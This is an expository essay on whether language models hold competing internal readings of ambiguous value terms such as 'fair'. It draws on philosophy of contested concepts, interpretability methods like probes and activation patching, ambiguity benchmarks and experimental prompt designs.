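# Do Language Models Internally Represent Competing Readings of Ambiguous Value Terms?

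## What it means for a model to hold two readings

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on an enormous collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in answering questions. Many of the questions people ask them depend on the meaning of a value term such as "fair", "harm" or "justice". These terms have several defensible interpretations, but a chatbot often answers as though there were only one, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls "ambiguity collapse". The answer alone does not show whether the other interpretations played any part in producing it. But a model's internal activity consists of numbers that researchers can record and alter, so they can look for the other interpretations there.

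A *reading* is one definite interpretation of a word or sentence. For example, "fair" has at least two readings in the question "Is it fair to recruit harder from an under-represented group?" If it means identical treatment, spending more effort on one group seems unfair. If it means treatment that takes account of relevant differences, fairness may require the extra effort, provided the group is under-represented because of an obstacle that others did not face.

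Both readings are established. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, trace to Aristotle the idea that similar cases call for similar treatment. They add that this doesn't require treating everyone the same, because a relevant difference can justify a different response. Discrimination law makes a similar distinction. *AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for British civil servants by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), separates direct from indirect discrimination. An employer who turns away a well-qualified applicant because of age or disability discriminates directly. A job advertisement that demands native English speakers discriminates indirectly, because it applies one rule to everyone but still excludes fluent foreigners. Someone who equates fairness with identical treatment will worry mainly about the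 employer, while the advertisement looks unfair only to someone who considers people's different starting points.

A yes-or-no answer does not reveal which reading produced it. Someone who thinks fairness means identical treatment can support harder recruiting if it means more advertising followed by the same test for every applicant. Someone who thinks fairness means taking relevant differences into account can oppose it if the group is small because of a lack of interest. The word "fairness" in the answer does not help much either. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which draws on the later Wittgenstein, points out that a user and a model can both use the word without this establishing that they mean the same thing by it.

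### Kinds of ambiguity

A *homonym* is a word form with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that holds money. A *polyseme* has related senses, such as "mouse", whose computer sense comes from the device's resemblance to the animal. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, surveys evidence that people process the two differently. The meanings of a homonym inhibit one another, while the senses of a polyseme often prime one another, making each other easier to access. Some sentences even seem to use two senses at once. In "The book is interesting but weighs two kilos", the content is interesting and the object is heavy. One theory holds that such senses come to mind together, so choosing one does not suppress the rest. Liu doubts that this theory is a full explanation, because "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" sounds wrong but "The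 school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" does not, even though both seem to combine the building with the people in it.

This evidence is about people, and a model trained on text may not work the same way. It does suggest looking for both competition and mutual support between senses. The choice of examples also matters, because distantly related senses, including many metaphorical ones, behave like homonyms in these experiments. "Mouse" may therefore be more like "bank" than its textbook label implies.

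The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) contrasts the ambiguous word "bat", which has two meanings, with the vague phrase "is bald", which has one meaning and many borderline cases. The entry also describes words that are merely general. "Aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, but it has a single meaning that doesn't specify which.

"Fair" may be a polyseme, as philosophers have argued "good", "ought", "need" and "reason" are. Or it may be more like "aunt", with a single broad meaning (roughly, giving people what they are due) that leaves open what is due to whom. In that case, people who disagree about what is fair have different opinions but mean the same thing by the word. The usual linguistic test for polysemy is to force both senses into one sentence and check whether it sounds odd. Liu explains that this test is unreliable in both directions,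 because a sentence can sound odd for other reasons and some polysemes don't sound odd at all.

### Contested concepts and rival conceptions

The best-known account of words like "fair" treats disagreement as part of their proper use. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) used that phrase for concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, where nobody awards points and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters keep calling their own side the champions, with respectable reasons.

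Gallie set out seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested. People must use the concept to praise some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. What counts as achieving it must stay open to revision as circumstances change. Each party must recognise that others dispute its use of the concept, and must have some grasp of the others' criteria. The last two conditions distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for different concepts. Everyone must acknowledge the authority of a common exemplar, some original performance or tradition, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

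Gallie requires users of a contested concept to recognise that others use it differently. A model that computed only the identical-treatment reading would not meet this requirement, so on his account it would not yet be using a contested concept.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1972, distinguished a concept from a conception, using fairness as his example. A parent tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind, but if a child later shows that one of them was fair, the parent will accept the correction and will not think that the instruction has changed. The parent invoked the *concept* of fairness, a shared idea of wrongful division or wrongful blame that people tie to many standard cases. A *conception* is a particular theory of why those cases are unfair. People who share the concept can hold different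 conceptions, which lead them to disagree about hard cases.

In these terms, identical treatment and attention to relevant differences are two conceptions of one concept. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats theories of justice as different answers to the question of what people owe one another rather than different labels for the same thing.

Scholars differ on how many conceptions of justice and fairness there are. Gallie thought that social justice, as people commonly used the phrase, could be described in only two ways, one based on merit and the other on co-operation to secure a worthwhile life for all who take part. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka sort Western theories of distributive justice into six groups. Leslie and colleagues report dozens of interpretations of "fairness" in contemporary English. An experimenter who tests exactly two readings has therefore chosen that number,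 and a model might be using a third.

### Why "fair" is harder to test than "bank"

When "river" comes before "bank", every competent reader agrees on the meaning, so a researcher can label a few hundred sentences and check whether the model's activity sorts them the same way. Even full context doesn't settle the meaning of "fair", because two people can know everything about the recruiting campaign, read the sentence correctly, and still disagree about whether the campaign is fair. The researcher can specify a meaning by writing "fair, in the sense of treating everyone identically", but then the activity may reflect the extra words. Asking experts for labels doesn't help much either. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes how law, social science and computer science use the word for different conceptions. It attributes part of the bitter argument over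 COMPAS, a program that scores how likely offenders are to reoffend, to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness.

The readings also overlap. Both condemn the employer who turns away a good applicant for being disabled, and they disagree only in hard cases. Larger theories overlap too. On Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's map, capitalism and socialism both distribute material goods to individuals, but differ over whether the basis is achievement or need. A model would presumably do much of the same computation for both readings, so the difference to look for is small compared with what they share.

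A person may use "fairness" without having a particular reading in mind, which hardly ever happens with "bank". Someone who asks the recruiting question may, like Dworkin's parent, invoke the concept and leave the conception to whoever answers. A model could similarly represent fairness in general while it processes the question and settle on a conception only as it composes the reply. Finding "fairness" active inside such a model would not show that the model represented either reading.

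### Inside a language model

Software first splits the input into *tokens*, common strings of characters that are often whole short words and sometimes fragments. Each token has an entry in a table, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called a vector, and the computation starts from these vectors. They pass through a stack of *layers*, a dozen or so in small research models and a hundred or more in some large ones. At every token position a typical layer does two things. A component called attention gathers information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms what is there. The layer adds both results to the existing vector:

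new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, and the probability of token *i* as the next token is exp(score of *i*) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these *next-token probabilities*, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One run through the layers is called a *forward pass*.

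In most chatbots, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the recruiting question, the only context available at "fair" is therefore "Is it" and any instructions that come before the question. Anything the model computes about fairness in recruiting must appear at later tokens, such as "recruit", "group", the question mark or the answer, so a researcher who examines only the activation at "fair" will miss it.

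Researchers use a few tools to study activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as which reading a sentence has. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. These items are called *features*, and ideally each stands for one concept. *Ablation* removes or neutralises part of an activation to see how the output changes. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another, for instance from a prompt that spells out identical treatment into one that does not, to see what effect it has. *Steering* adds a *direction* to an activation, or sets features by hand, to change the output. A direction is a line in activation space along which some property varies.

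A probe can decode information that the model never uses. Ablation, patching and steering change the model's computation, so they can show that an activation affects the answer.

### Four separate claims

"The model holds both readings" can mean any of four things:

1. The model can represent each reading. A prompt that spells out identical treatment and a prompt that spells out relevant differences produce different activations, and the difference carries over to new prompts.
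2. Both readings are active on one input. The plain recruiting question produces both in the same forward pass, which makes them *co-active*.
3. Both readings last to a given layer or token. *Commitment* is the point after which only one reading still affects what the model says, and the claim is about how late it comes.
4. The model registers that the input is ambiguous.

The claim that a model can represent each reading is fairly weak, because it doesn't imply that the model represents both whenever the term appears. A person who knows both meanings of "bank" does not think of rivers whenever a bank statement arrives in the post. A probe that separates two sets of prompts, each making one reading explicit, shows only that the model can represent each reading, because the probe has not yet been tested on the plain question, which specifies neither.

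Co-activity must be measured on the plain question, and false positives are easy to get. "Bank" has the same spelling in both meanings, so activity that tracks the spelling appears in both contexts and can be mistaken for the presence of both meanings. This problem is the *word-form confound*. The two readings of "fair" also share a concept, which adds a second source of common activity. An activation that lies between the two readings is not enough evidence either, because a single intermediate state can look like a sum of two separate ones until the two are compared numerically.

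A claim that both readings persist is incomplete unless it specifies to which layer and at which token. Both might be active in the early layers and reduced to one by the middle layers, or both might last through the whole question and be reduced to one at the first token of the answer. Because the model takes its own output as input, an opening "Yes" influences everything after it, though the model can still bring in the other reading a sentence later.

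A model can register ambiguity without doing anything else on the list. Writers often follow "Is it fair" with a hedge, so a model could learn a signal that people argue about the question without computing either reading. It could also compute both readings without any signal that they conflict. The stock reply that fairness means different things to different people is compatible with either case, so it is poor evidence that both readings are active at the same time.

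### The objection from missing intentions

Some philosophers would deny that a model holds any readings at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words get a determinate meaning on an occasion only from a speaker's intentions, and that language models have no intentions of the right kind. In their opening example, Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck in the window. Everyone else can see what the object is and takes the sentence to be about the sports bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, Sita's intention settled what "bat" meant. A model, they argue, only learns which numerical codes tend to follow which, so when it outputs "bat" there is no fact about which kind of bat it means. In their view, readers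 supply the meaning themselves by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call *ersatz* meaning.

A model looks up the same initial vector for "bat" whatever the word refers to, but its layers then mix in information from earlier words, so the vector for "bat" after "cricket" soon differs from the one after "cave". Their supporting claim that the vector is always the same is therefore true only of the initial vector. Their deeper argument, that structure alone does not determine what a system is about, does not depend on this claim. An AND-gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, has the same structure as the logical word "and", but the 1s might equally stand for high voltage or for a bright lamp. They also imagine a community whose language has the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on statistically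 identical text from that community would plausibly end up with the same weights.

Other philosophers have tried to explain how a model's words can have meaning without appealing to the model's intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the words inherit their meaning from the community that wrote the training text, much as a student can refer to the mathematician Peano after reading a single false sentence about him. Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, whose copies mean what the original meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both accounts. They argue that deferring to a community itself requires an intention, and that a model, unlike a photocopier, does not preserve the meaning of what goes into it. Even if the accounts succeed for "Peano", they do little to explain how a model could hold a particular reading of "fair". The community uses the word with several conceptions,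 so a model that inherits the community's meaning gets the concept but no particular reading of it.

The objection fits "fair" less well than "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe that it would be very strange for Sita to assert the "bat" sentence while undecided between the animal and the equipment. But someone can quite naturally call a decision unfair without having settled on a theory of fairness. People's intentions often don't select one conception of fairness either, so on this point the model is not obviously worse off than the person asking.

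A purely functional definition of "reading" is enough for an experiment. The identical-treatment reading is active when the model is in an internal state that regularly occurs on inputs people interpret that way, and that makes verdicts and reasons consistent with that reading more likely. This definition does not mention intention, reference or understanding, so the results of an experiment that uses it do not depend on whether Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about meaning.

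Which reading a direction is taken to represent still depends on the people who label it. They decide which inputs count as examples of the reading and which verdicts fit it, and the AND-gate argument applies to their labels too. For example, a direction labeled "identical treatment" may really track disapproval of the policy, or the vocabulary of one political camp, because these tend to occur together in text. Careful prompts can rule out particular alternative explanations, but never all of them, and no choice of prompts can turn a finding about internal states into a finding about what the model means by "fair".

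## Choosing prompts and checking that the model knows both readings

An experiment on "fair" needs prompts that differ in the reading they call for and in as little else as possible. The prompts come in triples, with one that leaves the reading open, one that forces reading A and one that forces reading B. The researcher can then compare the model's activations on the open prompt with its activations on each forced prompt. Before recording any activations, the researcher should check from the model's answers that it can apply both readings. If it can't apply a reading even when the prompt spells it out, there is little point in looking for that reading in its activations on the open prompt.

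Datasets of ordinary ambiguity have a similar structure. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 English sentence pairs, about a third of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous item comes with a rewrite for every reading. "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can mean that the speaker is worried about the cat or is breaking bad news. Nine crowdworkers judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. Their agreement was 0.12 on the ambiguous versions and 0.67 on the rewrites, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same check is worth running on "fair". People who reject a definition of fairness should still agree on which answer follows from it.

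Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, set three conditions for rewriting an ambiguous question. Each rewrite must have exactly one correct answer, that answer must also be valid for the original question, and rewrites with the same answer count as one reading. They also excluded rewrites that changed what the question asked. One existing dataset had treated "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous and offered rewrites for several different years, but adding a year only narrows the question. For the same reason, a forced prompt about fairness should interpret the word "fair" without changing the facts of the case.

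Their rule about matching answers works for questions of fact but fails for yes-or-no questions about fairness, because the two readings of "fair" often give the same verdict and the rule would merge them. Using several cases per reading, and identifying each reading by its pattern of verdicts, solves this problem.

### A worked triple for "fair"

The recruiting question won't do as it stands, because either reading can support a yes or a no. A usable version specifies why the group is small and what recruiting harder involves:

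"A firm visits rural schools twice and city schools once, because rural pupils seldom hear about its jobs. Is that fair?"

A companion case reverses the verdicts:

"A firm visits rural schools once and city schools once, although rural pupils seldom hear about its jobs. Is that fair?"

One of three opening sentences then goes in front of each case.

| Prompt | Opening sentence | Extra visits | Equal visits |
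|---|---|---|---|
| Open | By "fair" I mean that people facing unequal obstacles get proper treatment. | yes or no | yes or no |
| Reading A | By "fair" I mean that people facing unequal obstacles get identical treatment. | no | yes |
| Reading B | By "fair" I mean that people facing unequal obstacles get tailored treatment. | yes | no |

The definition and the facts come before the final question, so the activation at "fair" in that question can reflect both. The three versions differ in one word ("proper", "identical" or "tailored"). The researcher should check that the tokeniser splits these words into the same number of tokens, since otherwise every later token will be at a different position across versions.

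The open prompt needs an opening sentence too, or it would be shorter than the others. The phrase "proper treatment" suits that sentence because it adds almost nothing to the broad idea of giving people what they are due. Running the case without an opening sentence is still a useful check, because if the answers change, the supposedly neutral sentence has pushed the model toward one reading.

The equal-visits case helps distinguish a reading from a verdict. With the extra-visits case alone, reading B always goes with "yes", so a direction that seemed to represent reading B might only represent agreement. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many models consistently favoured "Yes" when they answered without reasoning first. A third case, on which the readings agree, is also useful. Both readings should condemn a firm that visits only the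 schools its directors attended, so a difference in activity between the two forced prompts can't be due to the verdict.

It could still be due to the words "identical" and "tailored". A second triple can force the readings without them, by citing a precedent:

- Open: "It was unfair that the teacher gave a favourite pupil extra time."
- Reading A: "It was unfair that the teacher gave a dyslexic pupil extra time."
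- Reading B: "It was unfair that the teacher denied a dyslexic pupil extra time."

Both readings condemn favouritism, so the open sentence is compatible with either. If a pattern found with the definitions also separates the precedents, it is less likely to reflect only particular words. The groups should vary too. If the extra help always went to groups favoured by one political camp, a reading of "fair" would be confounded with that camp's opinions.

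*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes the same contrast in educational testing, where standardised tests treat everyone the same and personalised assessment adapts to people's needs. The Difference-Awareness Benchmark is another source of cases. Other value terms can also have triples. "Harm" can mean physical injury only, or can include damage to feelings and reputation. "Honest", as Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, sometimes means admitting what one doesn't know and sometimes means staying objective instead of telling users what they want to hear. Their example for "harmless" is less suitable because the context changes the user's likely intention, not the meaning of "harm". In that example, a request for a post about strong national defence looks innocent by itself but suspicious right after the model has refused to promote military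 aggression.

Ordinary ambiguous sentences belong in the experiment as a comparison, because people agree on what their readings are. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) contains minimal variants of sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope". Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while replacing it with "book" leaves only one plausible reading. Garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they later have to abandon, are useful for testing timing.

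*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) built a balanced set of 1,660 questions and, as is common with such datasets, removed every item on which annotators disagreed about whether it was ambiguous. For value terms, this filter could remove the very cases the experiment is about, because people may well disagree about whether "fair" is ambiguous.

### Checking that the model can use each reading

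The simplest check is to run each forced prompt about ten times and count how often the verdict fits the reading. Tang and colleagues count a model as knowing an answer to a factual question if at least nine out of ten replies to the explicit version match it, and the same threshold seems reasonable here. Someone who hasn't seen the opening sentence should also try to guess the reading from the model's reasons, because a bare "no" is right half the time by chance.

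Correct answers to the forced prompts show that the model can apply a definition, which is necessary, but they don't show that it treats the definition as a possible meaning of "fair". A capable model will also answer correctly if the prompt says "By 'blick' I mean that people facing unequal obstacles get identical treatment" and ends with "Is that blick?", although "blick" is not a word. The precedent prompts help with this problem because they never define "fair".

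AmbiEnt tests this more directly. Liu and colleagues gave models an ambiguous sentence and one of its readings, and asked whether each of four statements was true: the sentence may mean this, it does not necessarily mean this, it cannot mean this, and it can only mean this. The first two are true and the others false. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got 63% right, where guessing gives 50%. It answered all four correctly for only 2.5% of readings, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of pairs of readings, it agreed that the sentence may mean either one, but also that it can only mean the first and that it can only mean the second. When GPT-4 was asked to write out the readings itself, crowdworkers judged 32% of its attempts correct, compared with 90% of the rewrites in the dataset.

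A third AmbiEnt test does not ask the model about ambiguity at all. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each unambiguous rewrite and measured how much less probable the model found them after the ambiguous sentence:

loss = average over continuations *c* of [log P(*c* | rewrite) − log P(*c* | ambiguous sentence)]

If the model allows for a reading, continuations that fit it should not be very surprising after the ambiguous sentence, and the loss should be small. The test compares this loss with the loss for a distractor, made by replacing a noun in the sentence with a related one. FLAN-T5, an older Google model, ranked all the true readings ahead of the distractor for 81% of sentences, where chance is about 33%. But crowdworkers accepted none of the rewrites it produced, and it answered only 56% of the true-or-false questions correctly. A model's predictions can therefore be sensitive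 to different readings even when it does badly at writing them out or answering questions about them.

The continuation test adapts easily to "fair". The researcher samples answers under each forced prompt and measures how much less probable they become under the open prompt, with "costly treatment" as the distractor. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone recording activations will have. Liu and colleagues warn that the probability of a continuation also depends on its style, so the researcher should remove or reword answers that repeat "tailored".

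### How newer models do

GPT-4's contradictions are a poor guide to current models, the best of which are close to perfect on narrow tests. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) covers words such as "here" and "this", whose reference depends on the situation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every level of reasoning effort, although the paper also lists it as the "authoring model", which may have helped it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.44 to 0.86 when allowed to reason first. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), models had to pick from a list the three types of ambiguity planted in each business task. About 92% of the types Claude 4.5 Sonnet named were correct, compared with 88% for GPT-5.1.

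A model can score well at detecting ambiguity by calling everything ambiguous. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 detected 84% of ambiguous pronouns under one prompt, but gave the right answer for only 36% of the clear ones. Under a different prompt, it detected 73% of the ambiguous pronouns and answered correctly for 42% of the clear ones. Any test of whether a model can detect the ambiguity of "fair" should therefore include questions in which the word's meaning is clear.

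*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it directly, but just answer it in ordinary use. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ambiguous requests without telling them that the requests were ambiguous. The models tended to answer in the first turn, and often assumed something the simulated user had not meant.

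Researchers outside the large companies usually have to work with open-weight models, many of which are much weaker. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four models with about seven billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. On AmbiEnt, three of them scored between 64% and 70%. About 65% of AmbiEnt is unambiguous, so always answering "no" would score about as well. The fourth, Gemma, answered "yes" to almost everything and scored 30%.

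Karamolegkou and colleagues then trained probes on the activations of these models, using 142 variants of the telescope sentence. From the fifth layer on, the probes distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous variants with at least 90% accuracy at the last noun and the final punctuation mark. The researchers conclude that the models encode information about ambiguity that they don't use in their answers. That may be right, but in this subset the last noun largely determines the label, because telescopes and binoculars make the sentence ambiguous while books and dresses do not. A probe that only recognised optical instruments would therefore score well. Matched prompts for "fair" carry the same risk if one word always predicts the label.

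### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Tang and colleagues distinguish W(*x*), the set of valid answers to a question *x*, from M(*x*), the subset that a particular model can produce. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" is ambiguous because it has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only the later film can give only the second answer. Larger models had larger M(*x*), but even for the strongest model, M(*x*) was much smaller than W(*x*) on average.

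Tang and colleagues estimate M(*x*) without a list of correct answers by having the model generate and check its own. The model lists possible answers six times. For each answer, it writes a clarified question to which that answer would be correct, then answers that question ten times. They keep an answer if it is the most frequent reply and appears at least six times out of ten. This removed many invented answers, especially from smaller models.

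For "fair", the loop could start from readings instead of answers. The model lists what the word might mean in the school-visits case, writes an opening sentence for each meaning, and judges both cases under each sentence. The loop keeps a reading if the model's verdicts under it are stable and differ from those under the other readings on at least one case. The loop might also produce a reading the experimenter had not thought of.

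The analogy with films is limited, because a model that lacks a fact can't give the answer, whereas almost any recent model was trained on plenty of text about both equal treatment and disadvantage. A small model may still be unable to apply the reading reliably to a new case. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that M(*x*) leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't turn into an answer. A triple that fails the output check should therefore be dropped from the experiment, but the failure doesn't prove that the model has no representation of the reading.

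### Which reading models choose by default

Once both forced prompts work, the open prompt shows which reading the model's answers favour. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) in effect ran a very large set of triples. They asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Each model judged compliance with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule broadly, and with an instruction to read it narrowly. They kept the cases in which the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts, and checked which one the unguided verdict matched.

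All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, some more strongly than others. The lean also depended on the rule. Most models read a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other harms narrowly, while broad readings dominated for a rule about supporting life, liberty and personal security. A researcher can compute the same measure for "fair":

lean towards A = (cases where the open verdict matches A) ÷ (cases where A and B give opposite verdicts)

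For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule about equality, fair treatment and protection from discrimination, the share was above 85%. That rule requires a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to equality, but most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with equality. The models may therefore have disagreed about whether a reply that never mentions equality complies, rather than about what fairness means. Telling the models how to interpret the rule reduced disagreement, which suggests that some of it came from different interpretations of the rule.

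Experiments on dividing goods avoid this problem, because every case is about fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide items among people who value them differently. In one of their examples, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. Several divisions have some claim to be fair:

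- Giving the third item to the first person and the first item to the second leaves each with 35, which is perfectly equal, but wastes the second item.
- Giving the first item to the first person and the rest to the second yields 45 and 65, the best possible result for whoever is worse off.
- Giving the first and third items to the first person and the second item to the second yields 80 and 40, the highest total.

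In another case, 32.6% of people chose the perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of divisions for the same case, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time, so a model may have an egalitarian reading of "fair" even if it rarely or never proposes an equal division itself. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked the equal division in any of the menu tests.

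The models' explanations suggest why. They assigned items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces equality. Finding the equal division requires searching through combinations, while recognising it on a menu only requires comparing the numbers. Even when Hosseini and Khanna told GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, it succeeded in only about 17% of its responses. A forced prompt can therefore fail because the arithmetic is hard, which is why the school-visits case has none. Also, "equal" in Hosseini and Khanna's experiment means equally satisfied, which is a different reading from identical treatment.

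These models are now old, but the wording of the question still matters. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that the criterion a model applied depended mostly on what the question asked it to decide, and less on the division it was judging. The exception was envy-freeness, the condition that nobody prefers another person's share, which models appealed to whenever it held. About half the time, people accepted divisions that met only a relaxed standard of fairness, while advanced reasoning models almost never did. So "Is that fair?" and "Which is fairest?" should not appear in the same triple, and a reasoning model's uniform verdicts should not be taken as evidence that people agree.

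### Training a model to give several answers

Another approach is to train the model to list the readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, taught a small model, Qwen3 4B, to give up to five answers, each with the interpretation behind it. One of their requests asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. The score depended on whether the request was ambiguous:

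ambiguous request: score = correct answers found ÷ correct answers that exist

unambiguous request: score = correct answers found ÷ answers given

The first formula rewards the model for finding every reading, and the second penalises it for inventing extra ones. Training required only the correct answers, not written interpretations.

After special training, Qwen3 4B found every valid answer for 74.1% of ambiguous database requests, up from 3.8%. Given the same instructions but no such training, GPT-5.4 reached 16.0% at its highest reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 14.5%. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B on three ambiguous requests for every unambiguous one, and without this adjustment it reached 9.2%. Human judges found that about 92% of the interpretations fitted the answers attached to them.

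Such a model could propose readings of "fair" for new triples. Training one on value terms would be harder, because we can check a database query by running it, but we have no comparable way to check a verdict about fairness. Saparina and Lapata point out that a question naturally gets several answers when annotators disagree, so people's conflicting verdicts might serve in place of such a check.

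A model's ability to list both readings is weak evidence that it represents both when it gives a single answer. It writes the list one item at a time, so it can work out the second reading after writing the first. Training also changes the weights, so even if the trained model's activations contain both readings, the original model's may not.

### What repeated samples can establish

Getting different answers to the same prompt doesn't by itself show that both readings were present and competed, because the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Suppose a model answers the open prompt 100 times, giving 60 yeses with reasons that fit reading B and 40 noes with reasons that fit reading A. Until the model picks the first word of its answer, the activations are the same in all 100 runs, apart from tiny numerical differences.

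The 60–40 split is consistent with several possibilities for what that one shared state contains. The state may represent both readings. It may represent fairness only in general and give "yes" a probability of 60%, in which case the model constructs a reading afterwards to justify whichever answer was sampled. Or it may represent only one reading, along with uncertainty about whether the firm's conduct satisfies it. Reasons generated after the verdict can't distinguish these possibilities, because the "yes" or "no" is already in the model's input when it generates them.

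Getting the same answer every time is just as hard to interpret. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before picking one. Saparina and Lapata used a common setting that keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 80%. If "yes" has a probability of 85%, it is the only token kept, so the model always answers "yes", even if "no" has most of the remaining 15%. Both readings may also lead to the same answer, or one may be active but too weak to change the first word.

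Sampling can miss answers the model knows. Tang and colleagues used a hand-checked set of 100 ambiguous questions and first established which answers GPT-5.5 could give when the question was explicit. A method based on fifty separate replies to the ambiguous question recovered 58% of those answers on average, and a single request to list all plausible answers recovered 69%. Saparina and Lapata found a similar gap when the untrained Qwen3 4B answered questions about a passage of text. Ten replies to an ordinary prompt covered every valid answer for 19% of ambiguous questions, and one request for several answers did so for 36%.

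Saparina and Lapata conclude that a model's output distribution does not inherently capture ambiguity. Their results support this for the answers that ordinary sampling produces, but those answers reflect only part of the information in the activations, so they can't rule out a second reading inside the model. An open prompt that always gets the same answer can therefore stay in the experiment, as long as both of its forced versions work.

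## Following word senses through the layers

Anyone looking for two readings of "fair" has to decide which layers and tokens to examine. Studies of ordinary ambiguous words help, because researchers have followed "bank" and hundreds of similar words from the first layer to the last.

### How context changes a word's vector

As with "bat", every use of "bank" starts from the same vector, so any later difference has to come from the surrounding words. *ICA Lens* (2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the side of a river.

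Attention brings those words in. Each layer has several attention *heads* working in parallel. In the phrase "the river bank", a head updates the vector at "bank" in three steps:

1. It multiplies the vector at "bank" by a learned matrix, which gives a *query*. It multiplies the vector at every position so far, including "bank" itself, by two other matrices, which gives each position a *key* and a *value*.
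2. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "bank".

The formula for the weights is:

weight on word *j* = exp(query · key *j* ÷ √*d*) ÷ sum of exp(query · key ÷ √*d*) over all words so far

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and *d* is the number of entries in the query. If "river" gets most of the weight, most of what the head adds at "bank" comes from "river", and likewise from "savings" in "the savings bank". The feed-forward network then transforms each mixture, and the vectors for "bank" in the two phrases already differ when the next layer starts.

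GPT-style models can use only earlier words, so in "The bank of the river" the vector at "bank" can't reflect "river". BERT-style models, which learn by filling gaps in text, can use the words on both sides.

### Finding the heads that help

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for individual heads that help to separate senses. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published *checkpoints*, which are copies saved at different points in training. They gave the models pairs of sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", for which people had rated how related the two uses of the word were. For each pair, they measured the distance between a model's two vectors for the shared word. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, these distances explained 15% of the variation in people's ratings, and in one with 410 million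 they explained 52%. The best model reached 60%, close to the 64% benchmark for agreement among people.

The small model's performance rose sharply between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. At about the same time, two heads in its third layer began to attend strongly from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. One of them eventually put an average of 76% of its attention on that word.

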